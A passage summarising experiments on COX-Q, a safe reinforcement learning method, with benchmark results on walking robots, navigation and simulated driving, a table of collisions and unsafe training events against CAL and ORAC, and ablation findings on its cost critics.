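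Li and colleagues tested COX-Q against about eight established methods on four walking robots and five navigation tasks, with ten seeds. On the walking robots, it learned faster than algorithms that use only fresh data and kept costs during training near or below the limit. In navigation, its returns were at least as high as those of the other methods, and clearly higher on the three hardest tasks. The critics underestimated navigation costs early on and the agent violated the limit, but costs eventually fell below it.

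A third benchmark simulated driving in traffic. The next table gives collisions in 2,000 test episodes and unsafe events during training. CAL has cautious cost critics but no optimistic exploration. The version of ORAC in this test uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q.

| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | unsafe training events | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
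| Intersection | test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | unsafe training events | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | unsafe training events | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q caused at most about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, although CAL caused the fewest. In the overtaking scenario, ORAC's low collision count is misleading because its car ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 episodes, while COX-Q's never did. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

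In the ablations, COX-Q's critics produced most of its gain in returns even without optimistic exploration. These critics pool their predicted distributions and, on some tasks, discard the lowest cost estimates. On the walking robots, optimistic exploration raised costs during training, and COX-Q's limits brought them back under control. In navigation, COX-Q, ORAC-style exploration and no optimistic exploration gave similar results. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated costs are a bigger problem than exploration when costs are rare. They also warn that training on pooled predictions may make the critics too similar in unfamiliar states, and suggest random prior functions as a possible fix.
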